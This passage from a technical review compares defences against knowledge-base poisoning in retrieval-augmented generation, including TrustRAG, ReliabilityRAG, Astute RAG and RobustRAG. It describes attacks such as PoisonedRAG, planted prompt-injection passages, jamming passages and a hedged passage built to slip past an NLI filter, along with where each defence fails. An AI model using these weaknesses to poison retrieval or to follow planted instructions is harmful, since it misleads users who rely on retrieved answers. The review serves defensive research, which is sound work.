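Both the proof and the simulation assume that the NLI model's errors are independent. This is a weak point because an attacker who finds a kind of answer that the NLI model fails to flag could get it past every honest passage at once. Shen and colleagues tested such an attack, using a poisoned passage that leads to a hedged answer naming both the right and the wrong option. When this passage ranked first of 50, it entered the final set on 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy was no lower, however (58% compared with 55%), because the model usually chose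 the right option when it read the passages together. Evading the filter made the passage less persuasive, as does reducing a lone passage's share of attention.

The proof also assumes that a passage affects the model the same way whether the model reads it alone or with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a passage that violates this assumption. RobustRAG avoids this problem when each group contains one passage, because the model never reads a poisoned passage together with a clean one.

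### How much the contradiction check contributes

Shen and colleagues placed a passage with a planted instruction last among ten. Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 12% without a defence and 60% with ReliabilityRAG. They then repeated the test, reversing the NLI model's decisions at random. With half the decisions reversed, which makes them no more informative than coin tosses, accuracy was still 51%, so about four fifths of the improvement didn't depend on finding real contradictions.

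The contradictions mattered more when the poisoned passage was ranked first. Accuracy was 49% without a defence, 68% with ReliabilityRAG and 55% with random decisions, so random decisions kept only about a third of the improvement. Two other parts of the method probably explain the improvement that doesn't depend on contradictions. Dropping unhelpful passages leaves the model with less irrelevant text, and the tie-break tends to exclude low-ranked passages, including a poisoned one in last place. Mistral 7B may also be unusually sensitive to the last passage it reads, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

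They argue that rank is useful evidence because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. Xiang and colleagues, however, consider rank too easy to manipulate and assume that the attacker can put poisoned passages anywhere in the list.

Whether a high rank is a sign of reliability depends on what the rank measures. A web search engine can take into account a site's reputation, which is hard to fake. In the PoisonedRAG attack, a high rank is no sign of reliability, because rank depends on similarity to the question, which the attacker tries to maximise. The ReliabilityRAG tests show the benefit if a poisoned passage ranks low, but not how often it would, because Shen and colleagues reordered the search results with a relevance model and placed the poisoned passages by hand.

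A version of ReliabilityRAG for larger sets of passages relies more heavily on rank. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 passages, with each passage 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it, and checks the answers from these pairs for contradictions. For Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time when the poisoned passage was ranked last and 22% of the time when it was ranked first. RobustRAG did better when the poisoned passage was ranked first.

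### Contradictions between true answers

Two passages can contradict each other and both be right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Michael Jordan was born. One passage gives 1963, for the basketball player, another gives 1956, for a professor, and a third gives 1998, which is false. Voting or selecting a consistent set of passages would keep only one of these dates, and could discard a true one because fewer passages support it.

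Their method, MADAM-RAG, uses a debate instead. Separate copies of a language model each read one passage and give an answer. Another call to the model summarises the answers, and each copy can revise its own after reading the summary. The final answer can include several options if the passages refer to different people or things.

On FaithEval, which tests whether a model can ignore misinformation, the debate improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points over other RAG methods with Llama 3.3 70B. In a separate comparison, repeating the discussion accounted for 5.3 points and the summarising step for 19. These results are only indirect evidence about poisoning. In their own data set, Wang and colleagues created misinformation by replacing the correct name or fact in a retrieved passage. Each question had at most two such passages and an average of 3.8 that supported a correct answer.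 They also found that a substantial gap remained, especially as misinformation increased. The debate also does not keep RobustRAG's separation, since a poisoned passage can influence the other copies through the summary.

### What happens when there are more poisoned passages

Jiao and colleagues compared RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG with their own clustering filter, GuardRAG. They gave each system ten passages, of which three or five were poisoned. The table shows the attack success rates:

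| Model and defence | HotpotQA, three poisoned | HotpotQA, five | NQ, three | NQ, five | MS-MARCO, three | MS-MARCO, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 32% | 30% | 22% | 40% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, RobustRAG | 30% | 33% | 24% | 30% | 27% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, ReliabilityRAG | 16% | 46% | 14% | 37% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, GuardRAG | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B, none | 74% | 77% | 68% | 80% | 72% | 87% |
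| Llama 2 13B, RobustRAG | 33% | 62% | 30% | 76% | 20% | 72% |
| Llama 2 13B, ReliabilityRAG | 18% | 48% | 14% | 30% | 12% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B, GuardRAG | 3% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 8% |

With three poisoned passages, ReliabilityRAG lowered the attack success rate in every case, although only slightly for GPT-4o on MS-MARCO. With five, it made GPT-4o more vulnerable on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO than having no defence. This is probably because the filter removes the clean passages when most of the passages are poisoned. Without a filter, GPT-4o receives both kinds and often rejects the false answer, but after filtering it may receive only the poisoned ones. The weaker Llama 2 still benefited from ReliabilityRAG because it accepted the false answer so often without a defence.

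RobustRAG also lost most of its effect on Llama 2 when the number of poisoned passages rose from three to five. Kim and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, as they measured high attack success rates for RobustRAG with four poisoned passages for every honest one.

Shen and colleagues report a more gradual decline. With four of ten passages attacked, Mistral 7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. But for this test they replaced every passage that lacked the correct answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it, so all six unpoisoned passages supported the correct answer, twice as many as in the worked example. RobustRAG may still have scored low because four poisoned passages would easily meet its keyword threshold.

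### Whether agreement is a good sign

The honest passages in that last test resemble the poisoned ones in attacks such as PoisonedRAG, because in both cases a language model produced several versions of a text that support the same answer. A vote counts each version as further evidence, which is right for the honest passages but wrong for the poisoned ones. A clustering filter may remove all the versions, which is right only if they are poisoned. The text alone may not show which case applies, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing malicious coordination from legitimate agreement is still an open problem.

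Shen and colleagues criticise TrustRAG for assuming that poisoned passages form a separate cluster, since attackers will try to make them resemble honest text. They consider contradictions a more dependable sign of poisoning, because a poisoned passage has to disagree with honest ones to change the answer. This is a good argument when most of the passages are honest. Otherwise, the contradictions remain, but ReliabilityRAG resolves them in the attacker's favour.

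Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose that there are two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and that each independent source is right with probability *p*. If *a* sources support the first answer and *b* support the second, the odds in favour of the first are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}$$

With *p* = 0.7, three honest passages against four poisoned ones give the right answer odds of 0.43, so the false answer looks more likely. But if one person wrote all four poisoned passages, they should count as one source. The odds for the right answer then rise to 5.4, even if that source is as trustworthy as the others. If the three honest passages all copy the same encyclopedia article, they should also count as one source, and the odds become even.

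A defence could keep a group of very similar passages but count it as one vote. If the passages are legitimate, this would do less harm than deleting them, and it would stop an attacker from winning the vote with paraphrases of one text. But similarity is only a rough guide to common origin, because one attacker can write in several styles and independent reporters can describe an event in nearly the same words.

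Provenance is better evidence that passages are independent. It includes who controls each website or account, when each text appeared, and whether it copies or cites another. Four new accounts that publish the same claim on one afternoon may well belong to one person, though breaking news can also cause several accounts to publish at once. An attacker can also create several identities, so this evidence is weaker where identities are easy to obtain.

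For collections outside web search, Shen and colleagues suggest using citation counts and author reputation for academic papers, or an author's seniority and the date of the last update for company documents. These details are better evidence of reliability than of independence, but they could still justify weighting some passages more heavily. Without such information, voting can't distinguish a poisoned majority from an honest one.

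## Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

When most of the passages that give an answer are poisoned, a vote among them favours the attacker. But an attacker who can only add texts to the collection can't change what the model learned in training, so that knowledge can serve as one more source to compare. Astute RAG, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG all use it this way and have the model itself make the comparison.

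### How Astute RAG combines the two sources

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method. In the first step, the model writes down what it knows about the question without seeing the retrieved passages. The prompt instructs it to write "I don't know" if it is unsure, and by default it may write at most one passage. In tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 0.69 passages per question on average, so it declined on about three questions in ten.

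The system then adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or external retrieval. The model groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict, and discards irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer with a confidence score for each group and selects one answer. The model writes these scores as part of its reply, so they are not measured probabilities.

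In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, and only one seemed to support Levi. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%, and answered correctly. In another example, the question was who won the Oscar for best actor in the year of *Titanic*. Ordinary RAG gave no answer because the passages were too noisy. With Astute RAG, the model recalled Jack Nicholson, found a retrieved passage that supported this, and answered with his name.

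### Which source to believe

Wang and colleagues compared Claude's own knowledge with ten Google Search passages for each of 1,042 questions. The two conflicted on 19.2% of the questions. In these cases Claude's knowledge was right 47.4% of the time and the passages 52.6%, so neither source was much more reliable than the other. Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts. Compared with always trusting the passages, that adds about 5 points to overall accuracy, which is most of the rise from 55.5% with ordinary RAG to 61.7% with Astute RAG.

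In tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, accuracy was 53.7% with ordinary RAG and 54.8% when the model first filtered out irrelevant passages. It rose to 57.9% when the model added a passage of its own before filtering, and to 59.2% with the full method. Removing the source labels lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about six questions. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from having the model write its own passage, and very little from telling it which passage that was.

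The errors in these passages were accidental. A harder test used the RGB data set, with five unhelpful passages for every question. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below the same model without passages, while Astute RAG came close to the unaided score. This test resembles a collection that returns only poisoned text, except that nobody wrote the passages to support a particular false answer.

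Zhou and colleagues tested Astute RAG against poisoned passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on NQ rose from 11% at a poison rate of 20% to 29% at 100%. On HotpotQA, it rose from 16% to 41%. The rates probably rose because Astute RAG's final step, like a vote, treats agreement between sources as a sign of reliability.

A stronger model can resist poisoned passages better, but it may need a prompt to recall what it knows and compare that with the passages. Si and colleagues tested Astute RAG, which has the model state its own knowledge first, on NQ at a poison rate of 100%. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was almost as high for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, as for the smaller Qwen 7B (84.5% and 93.6%). With Astute RAG, ASR fell to 10.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 53.2% for Qwen 7B.

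Internal knowledge helps less when the model knows little about the subject. On RAMDocs, the data set that Wang and colleagues built for MADAM-RAG, Llama 3.3 70B answered 5.8% of questions correctly without passages. Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.6% with ordinary RAG, 31.8% with Astute RAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG. Astute RAG may also have scored lower because it selects a single answer, while some of these questions have several correct ones.

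### The second stage of TrustRAG

TrustRAG's second stage follows the same idea in three calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question from memory in fewer than 50 words, or says that it doesn't know.
2. The model reads this statement together with the passages that survived stage 1, and consolidates them into one text. The prompt tells it to exclude irrelevant or conflicting passages and to favour the most consistent ones. It also tells the model to exclude passages that give a specific answer without context, or that resemble instructions to the system.
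3. The model receives the consolidated text and its original statement, with a warning that the external information may be unreliable. It judges how far to trust that information and gives a final answer. Zhou and colleagues call this self-assessment.

In one of their examples, the question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. A planted passage gave Levi's Stadium as the answer, and an honest one gave the SAP Center. Three other honest passages were about the team but did not mention its current arena, so a vote would have ended in a tie. The model's own statement also gave the SAP Center. In the second call, the model dropped the planted passage and kept the honest one that agreed with its statement.

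The third call is not always an independent check, because the consolidated text can contain the model's own statement. In the example about *The O.C.*, stage 1 removed both planted passages and left three that didn't answer the question. The model discarded these too, so the consolidated text was just its own statement that the series had four seasons. In the third call, the model treated this text as external information and judged it trustworthy partly because it matched the model's own knowledge. The answer was correct, but an error in the statement could have passed the same check.

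### Results with one poisoned passage

Stage 2 matters most when there is only one poisoned passage, since stage 1 almost never removes it. The table shows the ASR for PoisonedRAG with one passage injected per question:

| Model | Questions | No defence | TrustRAG, stage 1 only | TrustRAG, both stages | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 73% | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 81% | 47% | 18% | 16% |
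| Llama 3.1 8B | MS-MARCO | 70% | 47% | 11% | – |
| Mistral Nemo | NQ | 51% | 40% | 11% | 10% |
| Mistral Nemo | HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral Nemo | MS-MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | NQ | 39% | 35% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 48% | 46% | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | MS-MARCO | 24% | 24% | 8% | 13% |

The table omits Astute RAG's MS-MARCO result for Llama because the published figures are identical to another method's HotpotQA figures at every poison rate, which looks like a copying error.

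Adding stage 2 lowered the ASR by 16 to 41 points and restored accuracy. For Llama on NQ, accuracy rose from 43% with stage 1 alone to 82% with both stages, the same as the full system's accuracy without an attack.

The second stage also worked against a jamming attack, which plants one passage to make the system refuse to answer. In tests with Llama on NQ, TrustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 20–23% to at most 2%. A statement from memory helps because it gives the model an answer even if a passage states that none is available.

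### Checking facts and screening wording

In the second call, the model compares facts, but it also follows instructions to drop both text that resembles commands and answers that lack context. It could follow these instructions even on a subject it knew nothing about, so part of the improvement may come from recognising how planted passages tend to be written.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a prompt injection attack, which normally plants instructions for the model. Astute RAG compares facts much as TrustRAG does, but it has no rule about manipulative wording. With Llama, Astute RAG's attack success rate against prompt injection was 28% on HotpotQA and 14% on NQ, while TrustRAG's was 3% and 2%. Against the plain false claims of PoisonedRAG, the two methods were within two points on both datasets. We would expect this pattern if the wording rules helped mainly against instructions. The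 results for GPT-4o on HotpotQA don't fit as well, because TrustRAG had a similar advantage against both attacks (13 and 16 points).

In an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system, TrustRAG was run without the internal statement. Its ASR for Llama on NQ at a poison rate of 20% was 34%, compared with 50% for stage 1 alone and 9% for the full system. Reading the passages critically without a written statement therefore lowered ASR by 16 points, compared with 41 points for the whole of stage 2. Those 16 points can't all be credited to the wording rules, because the model can also compare passages with one another and may recognise a false claim as it reads.

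The wording rules also missed an obvious clue in one version of the attack, where each planted passage begins by repeating the user's question. On HotpotQA at a poison rate of 100%, with stage 2 alone, the ASR was 27% for this version and 28% for the version without the question. A planted passage that reads like an ordinary encyclopedia entry would give the rules even less to detect, and a legitimate one-line answer could break the rule about missing context.

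### What each stage contributes

The ablations for Llama on NQ show how the balance between the stages changes with the poison rate. Each cell gives the ASR:

| Poison rate | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both, no internal statement | Both, no self-assessment | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 39% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 19% | 41% | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| 60% | 3% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
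| 40% | 2% | 28% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 18% | 34% | 21% | 9% |

At poison rates of 40%, 60% and 100%, clustering provides most of the protection against the attacker's answer. At 100%, removing it raises the attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 39%. At 80%, it takes both stages to reduce the ASR to 1%. At 20%, the internal statement and the self-assessment both make a large difference.

Stage 2 still raises accuracy at high poison rates. At 40%, accuracy was 62% with stage 1 alone and 83% with both stages, although the ASR hardly changed. After clustering, the remaining passages often don't contain the answer, but the internal statement can supply it.

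Stage 2 alone is weak when many passages are poisoned, probably for the same reason as Astute RAG. The consolidation prompt favours the most consistent information, which may be the attacker's when most passages are poisoned. Stage 2 alone had a higher ASR than Astute RAG at every poison rate on both NQ and HotpotQA. At a 100% poison rate on NQ, its ASR was 39%, compared with 29% for Astute RAG. TrustRAG's lead over Astute RAG at high poison rates therefore comes from its clustering, not from a better comparison with internal knowledge.

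At a poison rate of 20%, the figures for Llama seem to overstate the benefit of clustering. Removing it raised the ASR from 9% to 18% on NQ and from 18% to 34% on HotpotQA, but stage 1 almost never removes a lone poisoned passage. With Mistral Nemo, removing clustering changed the ASR by no more than five points on any set of questions. The larger gaps for Llama may be due to chance or a difference between test runs.

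The ablations also don't isolate the consolidation step. Zhou and colleagues list a version without "conflict resolution" and call this component the most critical, but that version's results under attack are identical to those for stage 1 alone, so they seem to have removed all three calls at once.

The accuracy figures are also puzzling. Llama answered only 38% of HotpotQA questions correctly without passages. At a poison rate of 100%, nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned and stage 1 removed nearly all of them, yet the full system answered 67% correctly. Either the three calls draw out knowledge that a direct question doesn't, or the model had access to more unpoisoned text than the description suggests. Stage 1 alone reached 54%, so the three calls can't fully explain the gain.

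### SeCon-RAG's check for conflicts

In the second stage of SeCon-RAG, the model extracts the entities, main point and relations from each retrieved document, as in the first stage. It then judges whether the document fits the question, agrees with the other retrieved documents, and agrees with the model's own knowledge. It answers only from documents that meet all three conditions.

The published prompt is simpler than this description. Much like TrustRAG's third call, it instructs the model to weigh the external information against its own knowledge and give the best answer. It doesn't mention agreement between documents or require a verdict on each one, so it is unclear whether the system makes the three judgements separately.

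Si and colleagues removed each stage in turn, using Mistral 12B on HotpotQA at a poison rate of 100%. The complete system had an ASR of 8%. The ASR rose to 25% without the first stage and to 56% without the second. The main results give 3.6% for the complete system at this setting. The ablation probably used a different encoder than the main results did, since a separate test with SimCSE gives 8.2%.

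When TrustRAG used only its second stage, about 28% of attacks succeeded. The Mistral model, question set and poison rate were apparently the same, so the two second stages performed about equally well.

The similar results suggest that extracting entities and relations adds little to the comparison. Si and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG without this extraction in either stage. Including it lowered the ASR by 0.4 to 6.5 points in the PoisonedRAG tests. The smallest drop, from 4% to 3.6%, was on HotpotQA at a poison rate of 100%.

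### Siding with the retrieved text

Some methods resolve conflicts in the opposite direction, because a model's knowledge can be out of date. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) breaks the retrieved passages into simple facts and links them into chains related to the question. It then measures how each chain *p* changes the model's uncertainty about the answer to question *q*:

$$\Delta H_p = H\big(P(\text{answer}\mid q,p)\big)-H\big(P(\text{answer}\mid q)\big)$$

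Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, averaged over the answer's tokens. If a chain raises *H* by more than a threshold, the method keeps the chain as a likely correction to the model's knowledge. The model then answers from the kept chains. The threshold was 1 bit for GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, and 3 bits for Qwen2.5 7B.

This rule could help an attacker because it measures how uncertain a passage makes the model, rather than whether the passage is true. If a model is confident that Sam Altman runs OpenAI, an honest passage that names him adds no uncertainty, so the method drops it. A planted passage that names Tim Cook could make the model unsure, and the method would then keep it. The passage would have to cause considerable confusion, since moving from certainty to an even split between two names adds only 1 bit. A planted passage that fully convinced the model would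 add little uncertainty, so the method would drop it too.

In the main tests of TruthfulRAG, a model scores higher by following its passages. Liu and colleagues describe one data set, FaithEval, as a test of whether a model stays faithful to contexts that may be counterfactual. GPT-4o mini scored 4.6% on it without passages, 61.3% with ordinary RAG and 69.5% with TruthfulRAG. If the expected answer comes from a counterfactual passage, a high score means the model accepted false claims, which a defence against poisoning has to prevent.

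## Facts the model does not know or has wrong

Comparing passages with a model's internal knowledge protects an answer only if that knowledge is right, and many organisations use RAG because it is often missing or wrong. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes RAG as a default choice for private or fast-changing knowledge, which the model's training data either lacked or included in an older version. For such facts, the comparison can let a poisoned passage through or discard a true one.

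### Four states of knowledge

A model may know the answer to a question, have no answer, hold an answer that used to be true, or hold one that was never true. Astute RAG and TrustRAG can detect only a missing answer, because otherwise the model simply writes down what it remembers. Judging from their prompts, the comparison should work roughly like this:

| Internal knowledge | Effect on a true passage | Effect on a poisoned passage |
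|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees, so the model keeps it | Conflicts, so the model usually drops it |
| Missing | No effect | No effect |
| Out of date | Conflicts, so the model may drop it | Conflicts, unless the planted answer is the old one |
| Wrong from the start | Conflicts, so the model may drop it | Conflicts, unless the planted answer matches the mistake |

If the model doesn't know the answer, it can still compare the passages with one another and look for suspicious wording. But if no legitimate passage contradicts a planted one, these checks do little to stop it. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes another filter, lists plausibility against the model's internal knowledge among the conditions a poisoned passage must meet, but that condition doesn't apply when the model doesn't know the fact.

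A model's confident mistake can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but the model has learned 1931. One retrieved passage gives the correct year and a planted one gives 1940. If the model drops both passages and answers 1931, the attack has failed, but the model has also discarded the passage that could have corrected its answer. This error lowers accuracy but doesn't raise ASR. Astute RAG did correct a mistake of this kind in the example about *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, where four retrieved passages supported the right name.

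A system could try to estimate how sure the model is by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses this measure, called semantic entropy. High entropy could reveal missing knowledge, but the check would miss an outdated answer that the model repeats every time, because its entropy would be low.

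### True updates that look like attacks

TrustRAG's prompt tells the model to exclude conflicting passages. In the San Jose Sharks example, the model excluded a planted passage claiming that the team had started playing at Levi's Stadium, because this was "not the correct home stadium". If the team really had moved after the model's training, an honest report of the move would also have contradicted the model's own statement and the older article about the SAP Center, so the model would probably have excluded it too.

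The example about who runs OpenAI resembles a real event. In November 2023, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman and appointed two interim chief executives, one after the other, before he returned within the week. A model trained earlier that year would have had the same reason to reject accurate reports of these changes as to reject the "Tim Cook" passages.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often TrustRAG discards true updates, and their main tests could not have shown it. The three question sets date from 2018 and 2019 and the models from 2024, so almost nothing in those collections is newer than what the models learned.

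Whether a conflict is more likely to be an update or an attack depends on the kind of fact. Let *u* be the share of questions on which a true passage reports a change since training, and *a* the share on which a planted passage contradicts correct knowledge. If these are the only conflicts, the chance that a given conflict is an update is

$$P(\text{update}\mid\text{conflict})=\frac{u}{u+a}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of questions about office holders have a new answer and that attackers target 1% of them. Then about 95% of the conflicts are updates, and a rule that drops conflicting passages is nearly always wrong. If only 0.1% of questions about birthplaces have a corrected answer and the attack rate is the same, only 9% of the conflicts are updates and the rule works well. TrustRAG's prompt does not distinguish between these two kinds of question. Dates could help, but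 they would have to come from the provenance record, because an attacker can write any date into a passage.

### How much the models already know

The standard question sets contain many facts that the models can answer without any help. The table gives accuracy without passages, followed by accuracy with TrustRAG at a poison rate of 100%:

| Model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 57% / 75% | 70% / 64% | 70% / 85% |
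| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% / 67% | 70% / 83% | 75% / 87% |
| GPT-4o | 64% / 81% | 76% / 81% | 80% / 90% |

The nine scores without retrieved passages average 67%, so the model had correct knowledge it could use to reject a planted answer on about two thirds of the questions. It would know far less about a company's contracts or a hospital's schedules.

A simple formula illustrates how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of facts the model knows, and assume that an attack succeeds on 5% of known facts and 80% of unknown ones:

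$$\text{ASR}=p\times0.05+(1-p)\times0.8$$

At *p* = 0.76, GPT-4o's score on NQ, the attack success rate (ASR) is 23%. At *p* = 0.1, a guess for private documents, the ASR is about 73%. The 5% and 80% used here are assumed rather than measured.

The published results suggest that 80% is too high when honest passages are also present. With one poisoned passage injected, TrustRAG had an ASR of 4% for GPT-4o on NQ. GPT-4o could not answer 24% of the questions alone, so attacks succeeded on at most 4/24 of those, or 17%, even if they never succeeded on the others. The same calculation for all nine combinations of model and question set gives upper limits between 17% and 44%. TrustRAG therefore offered some protection even on questions the models could not answer alone, probably because the honest passages contradicted the planted one.

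Little can be inferred from these limits about collections where no honest passages compete with a planted one. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer on 70% to 81% of questions when a single passage was planted among honest ones, so 80% is not unreasonable when there are no honest ones. If the true figure is closer to 40%, the attack success rate at *p* = 0.1 is still 36.5%.

Clustering needs no knowledge of the subject, but if it removed every passage about a fact the model does not know, the model would have nothing to answer from.

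### Llama's score on HotpotQA

Llama's HotpotQA score rose from 38% to 67%, even though the model should have had almost nothing to read after stage 1. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the increase, and its cause is still unclear.

If the system works as the paper describes, honest passages can't account for them. Honest passages filled 1.4% of the places, or about seven of 500 for 100 questions. The code might refill the emptied places with lower-ranked passages, but the paper mentions no such step. NQ and MS-MARCO are less puzzling, because honest passages filled about half or more of the places there.

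The written statement from memory doesn't explain the gain either. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, accuracy at the same setting rose slightly, to 69%.

The wording of the other prompts may matter more. TrustRAG's last prompt instructs the model to give the best possible answer, but the paper doesn't include the prompt used when the model gets no passages. HotpotQA includes questions that compare two things, so a model that guesses when unsure can get many of them right that it would miss by declining to answer.

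Scoring could also contribute, because a longer reply is more likely to contain the expected words. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, retested TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B. Even with no poisoned passages in the collection, TrustRAG's replies contained the attacker's chosen answer on 12 more questions per 100 than replies generated without a defence. If TrustRAG's replies mention more candidate answers, string matching would also find the correct one more often.

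Another result suggests that the 38% is too low. Llama 3.2 1B scored 41% on HotpotQA with TrustRAG at the same poison rate, although it is much smaller than the 8B model and unlikely to have learned more facts. Without passages, Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well as Mistral Nemo on NQ and MS-MARCO but scored 19 points lower on HotpotQA.

Prompts and scoring therefore seem the most likely explanation, but confirming this would require testing TrustRAG's last prompt with no passages. If the 38% understates Llama's own knowledge, the standard tests favour the defence even more than the table suggests.

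### Recent and unfamiliar facts

RealtimeQA asks about news, so models should know fewer of its answers. Choudhary and colleagues used the same PoisonedRAG attack on RealtimeQA and NQ, with one poisoned passage among ten and Google Search as the source. The table gives the ASR:

| Model | NQ, no defence | RealtimeQA, no defence | RealtimeQA, RobustRAG with keywords | RealtimeQA, attention filter |
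|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 23% | 6% | 7–9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% | 5% | 7–9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 29% | 6% | 6–7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 7% | 17% | 3% | 9–20% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 27% | 4% | 9–11% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded between two and five times as often on the news questions. The model's missing knowledge is the more plausible cause, though the news questions could also differ in other ways. A shortage of accurate evidence is probably not the main reason, since Shen and colleagues found the correct answer in Google results almost as often for RealtimeQA as for NQ. Newer models may have learned some of these answers in training, in which case the effect on truly new facts could be larger.

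RobustRAG and the attention filter don't rely on the model's memory, and both still worked on RealtimeQA for most models. This supports comparing passages with one another when several honest reports exist. Choudhary and colleagues did not test TrustRAG or Astute RAG, so the table doesn't show how much protection those two would lose on recent facts.

Of the datasets used to test TrustRAG, RAMDocs comes closest to testing facts the model does not know, because Llama 3.3 70B knew very few of the answers by itself. TrustRAG did better on RAMDocs than the other methods compared, but it still failed to answer about 60% of the questions correctly. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 13.8% for Astute RAG. Zhou and colleagues do not report an attack success rate for this dataset, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the planted misinformation.

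On RedditQA, a set built from Reddit posts with naturally occurring factual errors, TrustRAG lowered the attack success rate from 43.8% to 11.9% and raised accuracy from 27.3% to 72.2%. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary misinformation, but without a score for the model alone, we can't tell whether TrustRAG helped on facts the model didn't know.

Testing models of different sizes is another indirect way to vary knowledge. With one poisoned passage per question, TrustRAG had these results, given as ASR and then accuracy:

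| Llama model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 23% / 46% | 8% / 59% | 26% / 51% |
| 3B | 28% / 54% | 13% / 78% | 20% / 73% |
| 8B | 18% / 66% | 9% / 82% | 11% / 83% |
| 70B | 15% / 70% | 5% / 78% | 9% / 87% |

Larger models generally did better, but they also read and follow instructions better, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the improvement. The 1B model's ASR on MS-MARCO is also misleading. It stayed between 21% and 26% at every poison rate, including those where clustering removed nearly all the planted passages. Many of the answers counted as successful attacks were probably the model's own mistakes or accidents of scoring.

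### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

A model that knows a fact may not use it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models by giving each a single text without prompting it to recall what it knew. Four of them followed the text 97% to 100% of the time when unsure of their own answer, and 94% to 99% of the time when sure. This supports having the model write down its knowledge first, as Astute RAG and TrustRAG do.

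*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) starts from the opposite claim, that models rely too heavily on internal knowledge when it conflicts with retrieved text. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) cites evidence for both tendencies. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers create the conflicts. Crudely swapping one name for another can make a passage implausible, which gives the model more reason to doubt it than a fluent false passage would. Poisoned passages are usually fluent, so the high rates at which models follow the text are more relevant here.

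Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found that they could shift a model between its own answer and the one in the text it was given by changing its internal activity along a single direction. A direction learned from simple factual conflicts also worked in RAG tasks. It seems to control a general preference for outside information, so strengthening that preference would presumably make the model more likely to accept poisoned passages as well as true updates.

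*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested six models both with and without defences. In these models, a single passage disputing the model's belief succeeded on 48% to 94% of questions without a defence, 24% to 73% with TrustRAG, and 8% to 86% with Astute RAG. The ranges reflect differences between models and question sets. The TrustRAG figures may also partly reflect a weaker implementation. With Llama 3.1 8B, *DenialRAG* reported an attack success rate of 47% to 54% for ordinary single PoisonedRAG passages under TrustRAG, whereas Zhou and colleagues reported 9% to 18%. Under Astute RAG, the lowest figures all came from GPT-5.2 and the highest from Mistral 7B, which suggests that correct knowledge protects some models much better than others.

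### Declining to answer

A system that can't tell which source is right could decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining is worth 0. If *q* is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With one honest passage, one planted passage and no internal knowledge, its chance of being right is about 50%, so it should decline to answer.

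*q* is hard to estimate. A lone passage about a fact the model does not know is usually not poisoned, so the average risk is small. But attackers choose which questions to target, so the average cannot be used to estimate the risk on those questions.

Under a strict rule, the model would answer only when its internal knowledge confirms the retrieved passage. If that knowledge covered 10% of the facts in a private collection, the model would decline questions about the other 90% and give only answers it could have given without RAG. Declining only when passages conflict would allow more answers, but an attacker could then block an answer by planting a single contradictory passage. This rule would also miss a planted passage that no legitimate passage contradicts.

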